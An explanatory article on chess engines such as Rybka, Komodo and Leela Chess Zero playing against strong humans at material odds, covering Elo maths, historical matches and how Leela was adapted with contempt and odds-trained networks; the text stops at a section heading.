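# Chess engines playing at material odds against strong human players

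## What is a game at odds, and how are its results measured?

A game at odds is a chess game in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. The weaker side normally has a full set, and the ordinary rules apply. The handicap is named after the missing piece: at knight odds the stronger side starts with one knight fewer, at rook odds with one rook fewer, and at queen odds with no queen. Players of unequal strength use odds because the result of an even game between them is predictable. With enough material removed, the result is uncertain even when the stronger player tries as hard as possible.

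The stronger side usually plays White and moves first. At rook odds, the a1 rook is removed, so the stronger side can still castle kingside, the more common way to castle. At knight odds, either knight may be removed, and players generally alternate between the two during a match. If the stronger side gives up the piece and also plays Black, the handicap is called odds and move (knight and move, queen and move). It is slightly larger because the opponent moves first. In a few set-ups, both players start with missing pieces. In queen for knight, for example, the stronger side has no queen and the weaker side has no queenside knight.

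Odds were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people played chess for money and a master had to give an amateur a reasonable chance of winning to get him to bet. The handicap also served as a rating, so a club member who needed a rook to compete with a master was called a "rook player". About fifteen per cent of the known games of Paul Morphy, the great American player of the 1850s, are odds games. The custom faded when chess clocks allowed a simpler handicap, less thinking time, and the general standard rose so far that a master could no longer give up a piece against serious opposition. It returned with chess engines, the programs that play chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and Deep Fritz beat his successor Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, and after that an even game against a good engine was no longer much of a contest for anyone.

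Beginners learn to value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, which gives each side 39 points at the start of a normal game. At queen odds the count is 39 against 30, and the blogger titotal calculates in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that the side with the queen has 30% more material. If the players then trade off all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18 and the lead grows to 50%. Trading pieces to make an advantage easier to win with is called simplification, and it is the obvious plan for anyone who receives odds.

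The standard piece values are rules of thumb. A rook in the corner does very little until lines open, often twenty moves into the game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report from the Leela Chess Zero project, whose engine has played most of the recent odds games, treats 3-3-5-9 as endgame values that have no bearing on the starting position. Results from odds games give rather different values.

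### What an Elo rating predicts

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A single rating means nothing in isolation. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players have D = 0, and each has an expected score of one half. A player 100 points behind should score about 36%, and a player 200 points behind about 24%. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a FIDE Master (FM) is rated about 2300, an International Master (IM) about 2400 and a grandmaster (GM) 2500 or more. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

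When an amateur rated 1100 plays a master rated 2200, D is 1,100, D/400 is 2.75, and 10^2.75 is about 562. The amateur's expected score is 1/563, or about one point in 560 games, which could come from one win or two draws. titotal, who puts his own strength at about 1100, rounds the same figure to 1 in 500.

That number is not very reliable. FIDE calculates from a printed table, which the formula closely approximates, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. But for any gap above 735 points, the table in the regulations of FIDE (2023) gives the stronger player 1.0 and the weaker player .00. The table is based on a bell curve, which, if extended to 1,100 points, gives the weaker player roughly one point in 17,000 games, thirty times less than the formula. Both curves fit well over the gaps at which people ordinarily play each other, but they differ widely at gaps where there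 are hardly any games to check them against. At the smaller gap of 500 or 600 points, ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* estimates that the stronger player would probably still give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games.

A more basic problem for odds games is that the formula assumes an equal start. The ratings come from games in which both sides began with the same sixteen pieces, so the rating difference, D, doesn't account for a missing rook. Adjusting D would require knowing how many Elo points a rook is worth, which can be measured only from odds games.

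### Performance rating and break-even rating

Analysts use the rating formula in reverse to calculate a performance rating, which is the rating that would predict the score a player achieved against given opponents. In Jerusalem in November 2025, a version of Leela Chess Zero played 31 games without a rook against humans whose FIDE ratings averaged 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. The formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition, so the performance rating is 2166 + 155 = 2321, the figure the Leela Chess Zero project gives. This is FIDE Master (FM) level. The rating measures the engine and its handicap together, so Leela without a rook scored as a 2321 player with a full set of pieces would be expected to.

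Thirty-one games are not many. Ordinary sampling error alone leaves a range from roughly 2220 to 2460.

The break-even rating is the human rating at which the engine and the human each score 50% at a given handicap and time limit. If the Elo formula described odds games perfectly, the performance rating would equal the break-even rating whoever the opponents were. According to Leela Chess Zero's report, the performance rating depends on the opponents. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it was 2417, almost a hundred points above the figure for the whole field and close to the report's break-even estimate of about 2400 for rook odds in slow chess. The report's explanation is that the engine plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones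 play on and give the engine a chance to win. The report calls this pattern normal for the odds bots, and it may well be, but the 17 games against titled players are too few to establish it. Either way, a performance rating against weak opposition is an unreliable estimate of the break-even rating.

### Time controls

Neither number means much without the time control, which is the thinking time each player has. The notation 3'+2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for every move. Lichess, the free website on which the odds bots play, and FIDE both sort games by estimated length. Lichess bases its estimate on 40 moves (*Frequently Asked Questions*), and FIDE on 60 (rapid and blitz regulations, 2023).

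| | Lichess | FIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated length | starting time + 40 × increment | starting time + 60 × increment |
| Bullet | 30 seconds to just under 3 minutes | no category |
| Blitz | 3 to just under 8 minutes | over 3 and up to 10 minutes |
| Rapid | 8 to just under 25 minutes | over 10 and under 60 minutes |
| Classical | 25 minutes or more | at least 60, 90 or 120 minutes, depending on the players' ratings |

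Lichess and FIDE both class a 3'+2" game as blitz. A game of thirty minutes a side is classical on Lichess but rapid for FIDE. FIDE counts the Jerusalem games, played at 90'+30", as 120 minutes long, which is its minimum for a classical game with a player rated 2400 or above.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that the time control in effect limits only the human, because Leela always moves quickly. In Jerusalem, the humans could think for an hour and a half while the engine replied at blitz speed. Extra time therefore helps almost only the human, and the effect is large. At rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference between 3'+2" and 90'+30" at about 600 Elo points. To account for this, the queen-odds leaderboard in *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Naphthalin, 2024) corrects every result for colour and time control and restates it at 5'+3".

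### Why FIDE and Lichess ratings do not mix

A rating compares players within one pool. Adding 300 points to every rating on a website would not change the differences between players or the predictions based on them. FIDE uses Elo's system, while Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later method that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, and its median player stays close to that. The two also have different player populations. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, ratings therefore cannot be compared across sites.

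The error can be large. In early 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds bots on his home computers, offered a prize to any titled player who could beat the queen-for-knight bot over 30 games. From the games at 3'+1", Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) derives four performance ratings for the same bot:

| Scale | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| FIDE classical | 2614 |
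| FIDE blitz | 2582 |
| Lichess blitz | 2860 |
| Chess.com blitz | 3036 |

Without its queen, the bot plays like a solid grandmaster on FIDE's blitz scale. Comparing its Lichess rating directly with Carlsen's FIDE peak of 2882 would wrongly suggest that it plays like a world champion. There is no fixed correction between Lichess and FIDE ratings. The gap is 278 points for blitz here, whereas Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* equated Lichess rapid ratings of 2500 to 2650 with FIDE ratings of 2300 to 2500, a gap of 150 to 200 points.

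### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. To choose the move, it searches through the possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. Each position it examines is called a node. The engine then works backward from the values at the end of each line, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Choosing the move that is best against the opponent's best replies is called minimax play.

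No engine can follow every line, because a typical position has about thirty legal moves, and four moves by each side therefore allow about 656 billion sequences. An engine needs a way to skip most lines and a way to judge positions where the game is far from over.

Stockfish relies on speed, examining millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. It abandons a line as soon as one reply shows that the line is worse than an alternative it has already found. To judge positions, it uses a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are corrected during training on a huge set of examples. Engines of this kind traditionally give their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

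Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project that follows the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network is much larger, needs a graphics card to run at a useful speed, and learned the game mainly from games the program played against itself. For any position, the network estimates roughly how likely each legal move is to be the right one, along with the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search then builds a tree of positions one node at a time. It starts from the position on the board and follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has barely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every position along the path. After thousands of these rounds, Leela generally plays the move the search has visited most often.

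The first knight-odds bot, in 2023, ran at about 25,000 nodes a second on a laptop's graphics card, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*. That is a tiny fraction of Stockfish's speed, but Leela is nearly as strong in even games because it evaluates each node much better.

In 2026 the best human can expect to lose almost every even game against either engine, with perhaps an occasional draw. titotal gives a rating of 3549 for Stockfish 14, a version from 2021, and 2853 for Carlsen. That gap implies that Carlsen would score one point in about 56 games. This is a rough estimate, because engine ratings come mostly from games between engines and are only loosely connected to FIDE's scale, and Stockfish has improved since 2021. Matches without odds against top humans would settle the exact figure, but there is little reason to stage them. The queen-for-knight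 results are better evidence of the engines' advantage, because an engine that can compete with grandmasters at blitz after giving up its queen for a knight is unlikely to lose to them in an even game.

An engine that is strong in even games is not automatically strong in odds games. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as the engine would. When the engine starts a queen down, nearly every line it searches therefore ends in defeat, and it has little basis for choosing moves that would trouble a human over moves that would not.

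## How did engines fare at odds before they were built for it?

Ordinary engines did well against grandmasters when they gave up a pawn, and badly when they gave up a knight. The evidence comes from a series of matches that began in 2007. Larry Kaufman was behind most of them, first while on the team that developed Rybka, the strongest engine at the time, and later as a co-author of the engine Komodo.

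The early handicaps were smaller than a whole piece, and some were a single pawn. At "pawn and move", the engine plays without its f7 pawn, which shields the king. At odds of the exchange, the engine starts without its queenside rook and the human without the queenside knight. Jesse Gersenson (2015), in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*, estimated pawn and move at about 450 Elo points, the exchange at 500 and a full knight at 1100.

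| Engine and opponent | Date | Handicap | Time control | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka–Ehlvest | March 2007 | a different pawn each game, engine White | 45'+10" | 5½–2½ |
| Rybka–Benjamin | August 2007 | a different pawn each game, alternating colours | 60'+30" | 4½–3½ |
| Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | 2007–08 | a different pawn each game, engine Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | July 2008 | pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2½–1½ |
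| Rybka–Milov (odds games only) | September 2008 | pawn and move (2 games), exchange (4) | 90'+30" | 2–4 |
| Komodo–Neuman | August 2015 | two pawns (5), pawn and move (1) | 45'+15" | 2–4 |
| Komodo–Movsesian | September 2015 | pawn and move (4), exchange (2) | 45'+15" | 4½–1½ |
| Komodo–Nakamura | January 2016 | four different handicaps | 45'+15" | 2½–1½ |
| Komodo–Smerdon | April 2020 | knight | 15'+10" | 1–5 |
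| Komodo Dragon–Wirig | July 2021 | knight | 15'+10" | 3–6 |

### Rybka, 2007–08

When Kaufman joined the Rybka team at the start of 2007, he wanted the engine to be able to give a grandmaster pawn and move in a serious match. *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes the matches that led up to this. The first opponent was Jaan Ehlvest, once the fifth-highest-rated player in the world. Rybka gave him a different pawn in each of eight games and won by three points. *Computer at Odds with Booked-Up Foe* (Soltis, 2007) reports his supporters' excuse that he was used to normal chess and the odds had forced him into unfamiliar positions. So Rybka kept all its pawns for a return match in July. Ehlvest had White in every game and twice as much time, and Rybka had no prepared openings beyond the third move, but Rybka won again, 4½–1½.

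Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion who had advised IBM's Deep Blue team, got better terms in August. Chess Daily News' *man and pawn odd versus rybka* reports that he chose the time limit himself and was confident that he would not lose. Rybka also had to play Black in half the games. It still won by a point, and its only loss was a game its team had to forfeit for setting an invalid option. If the replay of that game had counted instead, the score would have been 5–3. Benjamin tried again in January 2008 without extra material, but he had White in every game and draws counted as wins for him. Mark Weeks records six wins for Rybka and two draws. Kurt Utzinger gives the time control as 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, so haste does not explain the result.

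Roman Dzindzichashvili, a former top-ten player then rated 2548, did better. He played eight games with White and an extra pawn, winning two, losing two and drawing four, according to Chess Daily News's game-by-game report. Rybka narrowly won the tiebreak in July 2008, with one win and three draws. The tiebreak was played at pawn and move, the match Kaufman had been aiming for. In the third game, Dzindzichashvili built up an advantage worth two pawns but ran short of time and offered a draw. When Rybka played both sides from that position at three seconds a move, White won. Kaufman conceded that the match might have gone the other way at a standard tournament time limit.

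Two months later, Rybka lost a match to a stronger opponent, Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world with a rating of 2705. They played two games with equal material and six in which Rybka gave odds of pawn and move or the exchange, all at 90'+30". Rybka scored 1½ points in the two even games, but Milov won two of the odds games and drew the other four to take the match 4½–3½. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, partly blamed Rybka's habit when behind in material, which was often to block the position with pawns to make a draw more likely. Blocked positions suit a human defender because they contain few tactics to miscalculate.

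Kaufman had tried to discourage draws with contempt, an engine setting that assumes the opponent is weaker. Later engines express the assumed weakness in Elo points, but Rybka's simpler version used hundredths of a pawn. For the Dzindzichashvili tiebreak it was set to 60, which was supposed to make Rybka avoid a draw once its disadvantage was clearly smaller than 0.6 of a pawn. Kaufman used 50 against Milov and afterwards thought it should have been higher.

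### Komodo and the smaller handicaps

Komodo was much stronger than Rybka had been, and in Prague in 2015 it first tried a larger handicap. Petr Neuman, a grandmaster rated 2464, received two pawns for five games. He drew the first two, then won three in a row with a plan Gersenson describes as setting up a solid pawn structure, forcing exchanges and winning the endgame. For the last game Neuman asked for something more competitive, took only pawn and move, and resigned after 34 moves. Sergei Movsesian, who had been in the world's top ten in 2009, then lost heavily at pawn and move and the exchange. The second pawn evidently mattered a great deal, since Neuman won three games in a row with it, while a far stronger grandmaster lost at a handicap only slightly smaller.

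In January 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then a top-ten player, whom Kaufman called the best blitz player in the world in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*. Each game had a different handicap: pawn and move, a missing f2 pawn with Komodo playing White, the exchange, and three free opening moves for Nakamura with White still to play. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reports that he drew the three games at material odds and lost the last, where he had a lead in development but no extra material. At exchange odds he outplayed Komodo in the opening and Kaufman expected Komodo to lose, but Nakamura lost his advantage. By Kaufman's count, no grandmaster had yet beaten Komodo at that handicap in eleven attempts.

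### A whole knight

On 10 and 11 April 2020, Komodo started six games without a knight against David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, and lost the match 5-1. Peter Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, calls it the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster took knight odds at a rapid time control. About three-quarters of the predictions beforehand, many of them from grandmasters, favoured Komodo. Its rating was some 900 points higher than Smerdon's, which would give it an expected score above 99% in an even game.

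Smerdon lost the first game badly, as most people had predicted, after blundering in the opening and giving back the knight almost at once. Then he won five in a row. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon explains that he stopped looking for the objectively strongest moves and simplified the position even when that meant giving something up. In the second game he gave up a pawn to trade queens and later a second pawn to trade a pair of rooks. In the third he spent almost a third of his time deciding to part with a good bishop to force the queens off. Overnight Kaufman told the engine to avoid the French Defence, an opening that made the human's job easier. Smerdon switched to the Stonewall Dutch, in which Black's pawns lock the centre and leave few chances for tactics. The fifth game was the only win that gave him much trouble, and it took him 103 moves.

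Doggers quotes Kaufman's verdict that full knight odds was "just too much for a grandmaster" at this time control. The next attempt came in July 2021, when Komodo Dragon, a new version that used a neural network to judge positions, played nine games at knight odds against Anthony Wirig, a grandmaster rated close to 2500. Dragon won one game, drew four and lost four. It won the match 5–4 only because the two sides had agreed to count draws as wins for the engine. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match*, Kaufman (2021) wrote that beating an active grandmaster at knight odds under normal scoring was "still a goal for the future".

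In the Wirig match, it also mattered which knight was missing. Dragon scored 2½ out of 5 without its kingside knight and only ½ out of 4 without the queenside one. Kaufman attributes the difference to the first two moves. White's best chance of an open, tactical game is to advance the king's pawn, but Black can challenge it at once with the queen's pawn and recapture with the queen. White normally gains time by attacking the queen with the queenside knight. Without that knight, Black's queen stands comfortably in the middle of the board, and Kaufman thinks White's other first moves don't set Black enough problems.

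Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters at knight odds, according to Marcogio9 (2024) in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, a post on the Leela project's blog. The Elo formula predicts that score, 7 points out of 21, for a player rated 120 points below the opposition. If all three opponents were near 2500, as Wirig was, Dragon without a knight performed at about 2380, a little below the usual level of an International Master. Its score was the best any engine had achieved in official matches at knight odds with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move.

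Engines did better at odds in faster games. In March 2025 Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier the best engine, Komodo, was roughly even with average grandmasters at knight odds in 3'+2" blitz, but could barely give knight odds to players rated 2100 in classical games. He wrote that some people might have imagined engines one day breaking even at rook odds, but anyone who suggested queen odds would have been thought to be joking.

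### An amateur against Stockfish

The grandmaster matches don't show how a weak player would fare with more material. In 2023 titotal tested this by removing pieces from Stockfish 14's side in the Lichess board editor and playing against it himself. He set the engine to level 8, the site's highest, where it took one second a move and searched to a depth of 22. He later repeated the queen-odds games on the site's analysis board, where the engine searched deeper, and still won easily.

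| Stockfish's missing material | Extra points for titotal | Result | titotal's "equivalent Elo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | lost 1 of 10 games | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | 6 | won 2, lost 2 | about 3549 |
| Rook | 5 | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more | about 2750 |
| Knight | 3 | lost every game | none given |

The last column is a rough estimate of the rating a player would need to get the same results against Stockfish from an even start. titotal puts his success rate with the extra rook at about 2%, and the Elo formula converts that to a rating closer to 2870 than 2750. The four games with the extra bishops are too few to show much, since a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would still win two of four decisive games about one time in five. The gap between the queen and rook results is too large for these errors to explain.

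With an extra queen, he avoided gross blunders and traded pieces whenever he could, as Neuman and Smerdon did. Stockfish often won pawns and sometimes a piece with tactical tricks, but the trades left it too few pieces to win back a queen's worth of material before the game was decided. He lost only once, when he blundered his queen.

The extra rook was nominally worth only one point less than the two bishops, yet titotal lost about twenty games in a row with it. He blames the rook's slow start, because he was in effect playing an even game until it came into play, and by then Stockfish had taken back most of his lead. In one game he still had an extra pawn and a rook for a knight. He moved the rook to stop Stockfish's knight from attacking it and his king at once, but Stockfish checked with the knight from another square, drove the king back, and attacked both pieces with a bishop. He finally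 won with an opening that let him trade most of the pieces early and reach a knight endgame two pawns up.

titotal went on to argue that superior intelligence cannot make up for every shortage of resources. As a measurement of Stockfish the experiment is sound enough. Whether it measures what the best possible player could do without a queen is another matter, and an observation of his own gives a reason for doubt. As a child he had received queen odds from his father, a strong club player, and had still lost many of the games. He put this down to a child's inability to use an extra queen, which is surely part of it. But he also suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, because a person could choose the traps that he in particular was likely to fall into.

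### Why minimax play fails in a lost position

Stockfish, Rybka and Komodo all rely on minimax, which assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. That assumption is safe in an even game against a strong opponent, but in a lost position it leads the engine to choose moves that lose slowly.

Suppose an engine is a knight down and has two candidate moves. Move A trades a pair of pieces and leaves it four pawns behind in a simple position. Move B keeps the pieces on the board and has only one correct reply. If the opponent finds that reply, the engine is six pawns behind. After any other reply, the engine wins the knight back and the game is level. The human opponent finds the correct reply 80% of the time.

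Written as a formula, the minimax rule is:

value of move m = the minimum, over all replies r, of v(m, r)

Here v(m, r) is the value to the engine of the position after move m and reply r. Move A is worth −4 and move B is worth −6, so the engine plays A. The 20% chance of a mistake does not enter into the calculation at all. Exploitative play means choosing the move that scores best against the errors a particular kind of opponent makes, so it weights each reply by how likely that opponent is to choose it:

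value of move m = the sum, over all replies r, of p(r | m) × v(m, r)

The new term, p(r | m), is the probability that this opponent answers m with r. If v still counts pawns, B is worth 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 0 = −4.8, and A remains the better move. The probabilities help only when v measures the expected result of the game. Positions four and six pawns down are both lost, so each is worth close to zero. A level position against a much weaker human is worth nearly a full point. A is then worth about 0 and B almost 0.2.

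One such test usually fails, but the engine can try several in a game. The opponent passes five in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one of five moves like B succeeds 67% of the time. This assumes that the tests are independent and that the engine can keep finding them after each failure. That is optimistic, because every failure leaves the engine further behind. Still, A is worse in this respect too, because each trade removes pieces the engine would need for the next trap. The engine has to keep the game complicated for longer against a stronger human. If the opponent finds the right reply 95% of the time, at least one of five tests succeeds only 23% of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 64% of the time.

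Against another engine, B is a bad move because the opponent would always find the reply. Engine developers test their programs mostly against other engines, so they had little reason to want moves like B. More computing power would not have changed the choice either. If a knight down is a lost position, an engine that could see to the end of every line would classify both A and B as losses, with no basis for choosing between them. In 2021 Kaufman found something similar in simulations, which suggested that Dragon, when a knight down, gained nothing from using more time than it would in a blitz game.

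In the first game against Nakamura, Komodo had gained a small advantage, but then it traded its knight for a bishop and reached a position that was easy to draw. Kaufman notes in ChessBase's report that computers assume the opponent "will see what they see", which he calls a poor assumption for a handicap game. Against an opponent who makes no mistakes, a draw is a good result for the side that is behind. Rybka's blocked positions against Milov are another example, and Smerdon's pawn sacrifices probably worked for the same reason. An engine that is three points down and wins a pawn in a queen trade has reduced its deficit to two by the standard count, but its practical chances have fallen.

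Human masters who gave odds played differently. Morphy beat amateurs at odds of a knight, a rook or even his queen, and he was far weaker than any modern engine. His opponents were presumably weak too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the engines' results at odds were worse than their strength should have allowed.

Contempt was a partial remedy. Kaufman wrote in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (2020) that he planned to set it between 100 and 250 for the match, but Komodo still lost 5–1. A setting that discourages draws, as Rybka's did, makes the engine keep playing but doesn't help it predict which replies a human is likely to miss.

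### What commenters made of it in 2023

Readers of titotal's post raised two objections to treating Stockfish as the best possible player at queen odds. One was that its training lacked such positions. Stockfish's neural network learns from positions that arise when engines play chess, and no competent engine loses its queen for nothing in the opening. A queen-odds game therefore starts from a kind of position that was rare in the network's training, while the human can play much as usual. On this view, the human's advantage was larger than the missing queen alone. One commenter pointed out that when DeepMind tested rule variants with Kramnik, it trained AlphaZero from scratch for each one, even for changes as small as a ban on castling in the first ten moves.

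Another reader doubted that queen-odds positions were so unfamiliar to engines. Most of them can in principle occur in an ordinary game, and an engine's search includes many absurd positions that it must evaluate well enough to reject. An engine that learns by playing itself also makes wild blunders early in training. The reply was that those early games come from near-random play, and that later training would have washed out what the network learned from them. Neither side had data. Sixteen years earlier, Ehlvest's supporters had made the same argument about unfamiliar positions on his behalf.

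The other objection was that Stockfish looked for the move that would hold up best against perfect play, without trying to induce human errors. That is a different task from beating an 1100-rated player at queen odds.

Kaufman's matches give some support to this second explanation. Komodo's evaluation in 2016 combined automatic tuning with Kaufman's judgment as a grandmaster, so a gap in a neural network's training cannot explain why Nakamura drew with it so easily. Dragon, which had a neural network trained on examples, did better at knight odds than the older Komodo, though the opponents were different and the matches short. Neither fact settles the question for Stockfish. The two explanations call for different fixes. Training on odds positions should help if the network lacked such training, even if the engine still assumes perfect replies, while a better model of the opponent should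 help if the problem was the engine's aim, even with an unchanged network.

Either way, several commenters expected an engine built for odds to do far better than Stockfish had. They gave no figures and did not say which repair would matter more, but their loose prediction implied that titotal had found a lower limit on what an engine can do without its queen. The prediction came true, but with an engine that combined the two repairs.

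## How was Leela made to play well with a piece missing?

Leela's developers made three changes. In July 2023 they added contempt, a way for the engine to value positions for a game against a weaker opponent. In the autumn of 2024 they retrained its neural network on odds games, and in February 2025 they changed how its search treats the opponent's replies. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* traces the project to a Leela developer with the online name Naphthalin, who suggested that contempt would make the engine much better at giving odds. For about a year the odds bots were ordinary Leela with contempt switched on.

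### Contempt based on wins, draws and losses

Leela's network used to estimate only the expected score of a position. Since February 2019 it has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss (WDL) separately. Suppose one position ends in a draw 90% of the time and each side wins 5% of the time, while another ends in a draw 20% of the time and each side wins 40%. Both have an expected score of one half, but against a much weaker player the position with fewer draws is worth far more.

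Rybka's contempt changed only the value of a draw. Leela got a similar setting in March 2020, but it had little effect on the engine's choice of openings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Lc0 is short for Leela Chess Zero). The July 2023 version adjusts the network's probabilities of a win, draw and loss. The user enters a calibration Elo (the assumed strength of Leela's side) and a contempt (the assumed rating gap in Elo points). The program converts the probabilities into those it would expect between two such players, and the search uses the converted figures.

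The conversion takes account of how sharp a position is, meaning how likely it is that somebody wins. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* gives a formula that a Leela developer supplied from the contempt feature:

sharpness = (2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)))²

W and L are the chances of a win and a loss, and ln is the natural logarithm. The position with 90% draws has a sharpness of about 0.12, and the one with 20% draws about 6.1. Trades tend to lower sharpness. In an equal position from one of the blogger's games, it fell from 0.31 to 0.16 after the queens and rooks were traded. Positions with the same evaluation can differ widely in sharpness. Stockfish evaluated two of the blog's examples at about −0.5, but their sharpness was 1.8 and 0.14. In the sharper one, White was down a piece and three pawns, but Black had serious trouble getting his pieces into play.

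Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, noticed that this formula matches an older model of chess results, and a reply in the same discussion traced the model to the programmer Rémi Coulom. It describes a position with two numbers, both in Elo points. One is the lead b, and the other is the drawing margin e:

W = 1 / (1 + 10^((e − b)/400))

L = 1 / (1 + 10^((e + b)/400))

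The remaining probability is the chance of a draw. With e = 0 there are no draws, and the model becomes the ordinary Elo formula. A larger margin makes draws more common, and sharpness is proportional to 1/e².

A simplified version of contempt adds the assumed rating gap to b and leaves e unchanged. Leela's own conversion is more elaborate but works in the same direction. With a gap of 250 points, the expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.58 in the position with 90% draws, and from 0.50 to 0.80 in the sharper position, where each side wins 40% of the time. The search therefore favors the sharper position. It will also tend to avoid trades, since they usually make a position less sharp.

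Leela Chess Zero's first published settings for knight odds were a calibration of 2700 and a contempt of 250. By early 2024 the knight-odds bot was using 3300 and 450, according to Leela Chess Zero. The same contempt has less effect at a higher calibration, so the increase was smaller than it looks.

Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the original contempt feature used a rating scale designed for games between top engines, so its numbers did not match human ratings. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, the user had to enter 2750 and 2550, a difference of 200 points instead of 400. A contempt of 250 probably stood for a real gap of more than 400 points. The next version of the engine corrected the scale.

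Neither setting weakens Leela's play, and the search still finds tactics well beyond the assumed level. Contempt changes only the values of positions, not the moves the network suggests, so the Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes if the engine is to depart from its usual choices. On the opponent's turn, the search still looks for the best reply, but now judges replies by the converted probabilities.

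Contempt alone let Leela play reasonably at odds of up to a rook and a knight together. Naphthalin later observed that the best settings for larger handicaps differed little from those for a knight. This suggested that the main benefit at any handicap was that the engine played sensible openings and avoided forced trades. Its play still worsened quickly as the handicap grew. In early 2024, the project estimated that at full queen odds the bot's strength was about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale, a level that many club players exceed.

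### Networks trained on odds games

Leela played worst without its bishops. A bishop covers squares of only one colour, so without it those squares and the pawns on them are harder to defend. The ordinary network did not account for those weaknesses and, in Naphthalin's words, seemed to "hallucinate" the missing bishops "back into existence".

The likely cause is the network's training. In an ordinary game a bishop can't leave its starting square until one of the pawns in front of it moves, so the training games rarely included positions with those pawns at home and the bishop gone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the queen starts behind its own pawns too. Losing a single bishop also leaves an imbalance between light and dark squares that lasts far beyond the opening. LeelaPieceOdds, the bot that offers combinations of missing pieces, therefore removes both bishops or neither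 in all games that count for its ranking.

The network itself needed different training, because more contempt could not fix this fault. Contempt converts the network's estimate, so if that estimate doesn't account for a weakness, the converted estimate doesn't either.

Marcogio9 described the new method in November 2024. The developers started with a strong ordinary Leela network and trained it further on games in which Leela, using contempt, played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. This produced an odds network, and other contributors soon applied the method to larger handicaps. Someone who goes by Noah trained a network for queen odds and published it with the training data.

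The imitation humans are also neural networks, but they learned from games between people, so they tend to make the moves and mistakes people make. The project first used existing ones, such as Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, which are numbered for the ratings of the players they imitate. According to notune's *LeelaQueenOdds*, the training games for queen odds used Maia 1900, and testing used a version of Maia 2200. Members of the project later made their own human-imitating networks.

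In the training games, the two sides never switch colours. Lucario6607, who generated many of these games, explains why in Kaufman's discussion thread. If White is always the engine with a piece missing and Black is always the imitation human, the network learns odds play for White's moves and human play for Black's. The search can then look for positions where a person is likely to make a mistake.

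This supplies both the probability of each reply and the value of the position after it, which exploitative play requires. The values come from the results of games against fallible opponents, so the queen-odds network rates its starting position as completely equal, as notune warns anyone considering it for ordinary chess.

Lucario6607 estimates that the early odds networks needed 100,000 training games and later ones more than 400,000. AlphaZero had played 44 million games against itself by the time it surpassed Stockfish. The odds networks need far fewer because they start from a network that already plays excellent chess. Kaufman thinks training one from nothing would take millions of games, though it might eventually be stronger. Because so few games are needed, training is cheap. The developers often use their own computers, and notune thanks a sponsor for a little over $200 of rented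 computing for a later queen-odds network.

Leela's network was trained only with the engine as White. This is a drawback when Leela plays Black, because the program has to swap the colours before each evaluation and swap them back afterwards. In games at 3'+2" in March and April 2025, the break-even rating at queen odds was 2767 on Lichess's blitz scale with Leela as White and 2607 with Leela as Black. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) links this 160-point gap to the one-sided training. But moving second probably accounts for most of it, since Naphthalin estimates that colour alone is worth about 100 points in odds chess.

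With an odds network, Leela no longer needed contempt. The network suggested suitable moves from the start, so Leela chose reasonable moves after searching fewer nodes. It improved most when several pieces were missing. Kaufman calls the odds networks much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. However, beyond a certain point, the engine played worse when it searched more.

### Why more search made the results worse

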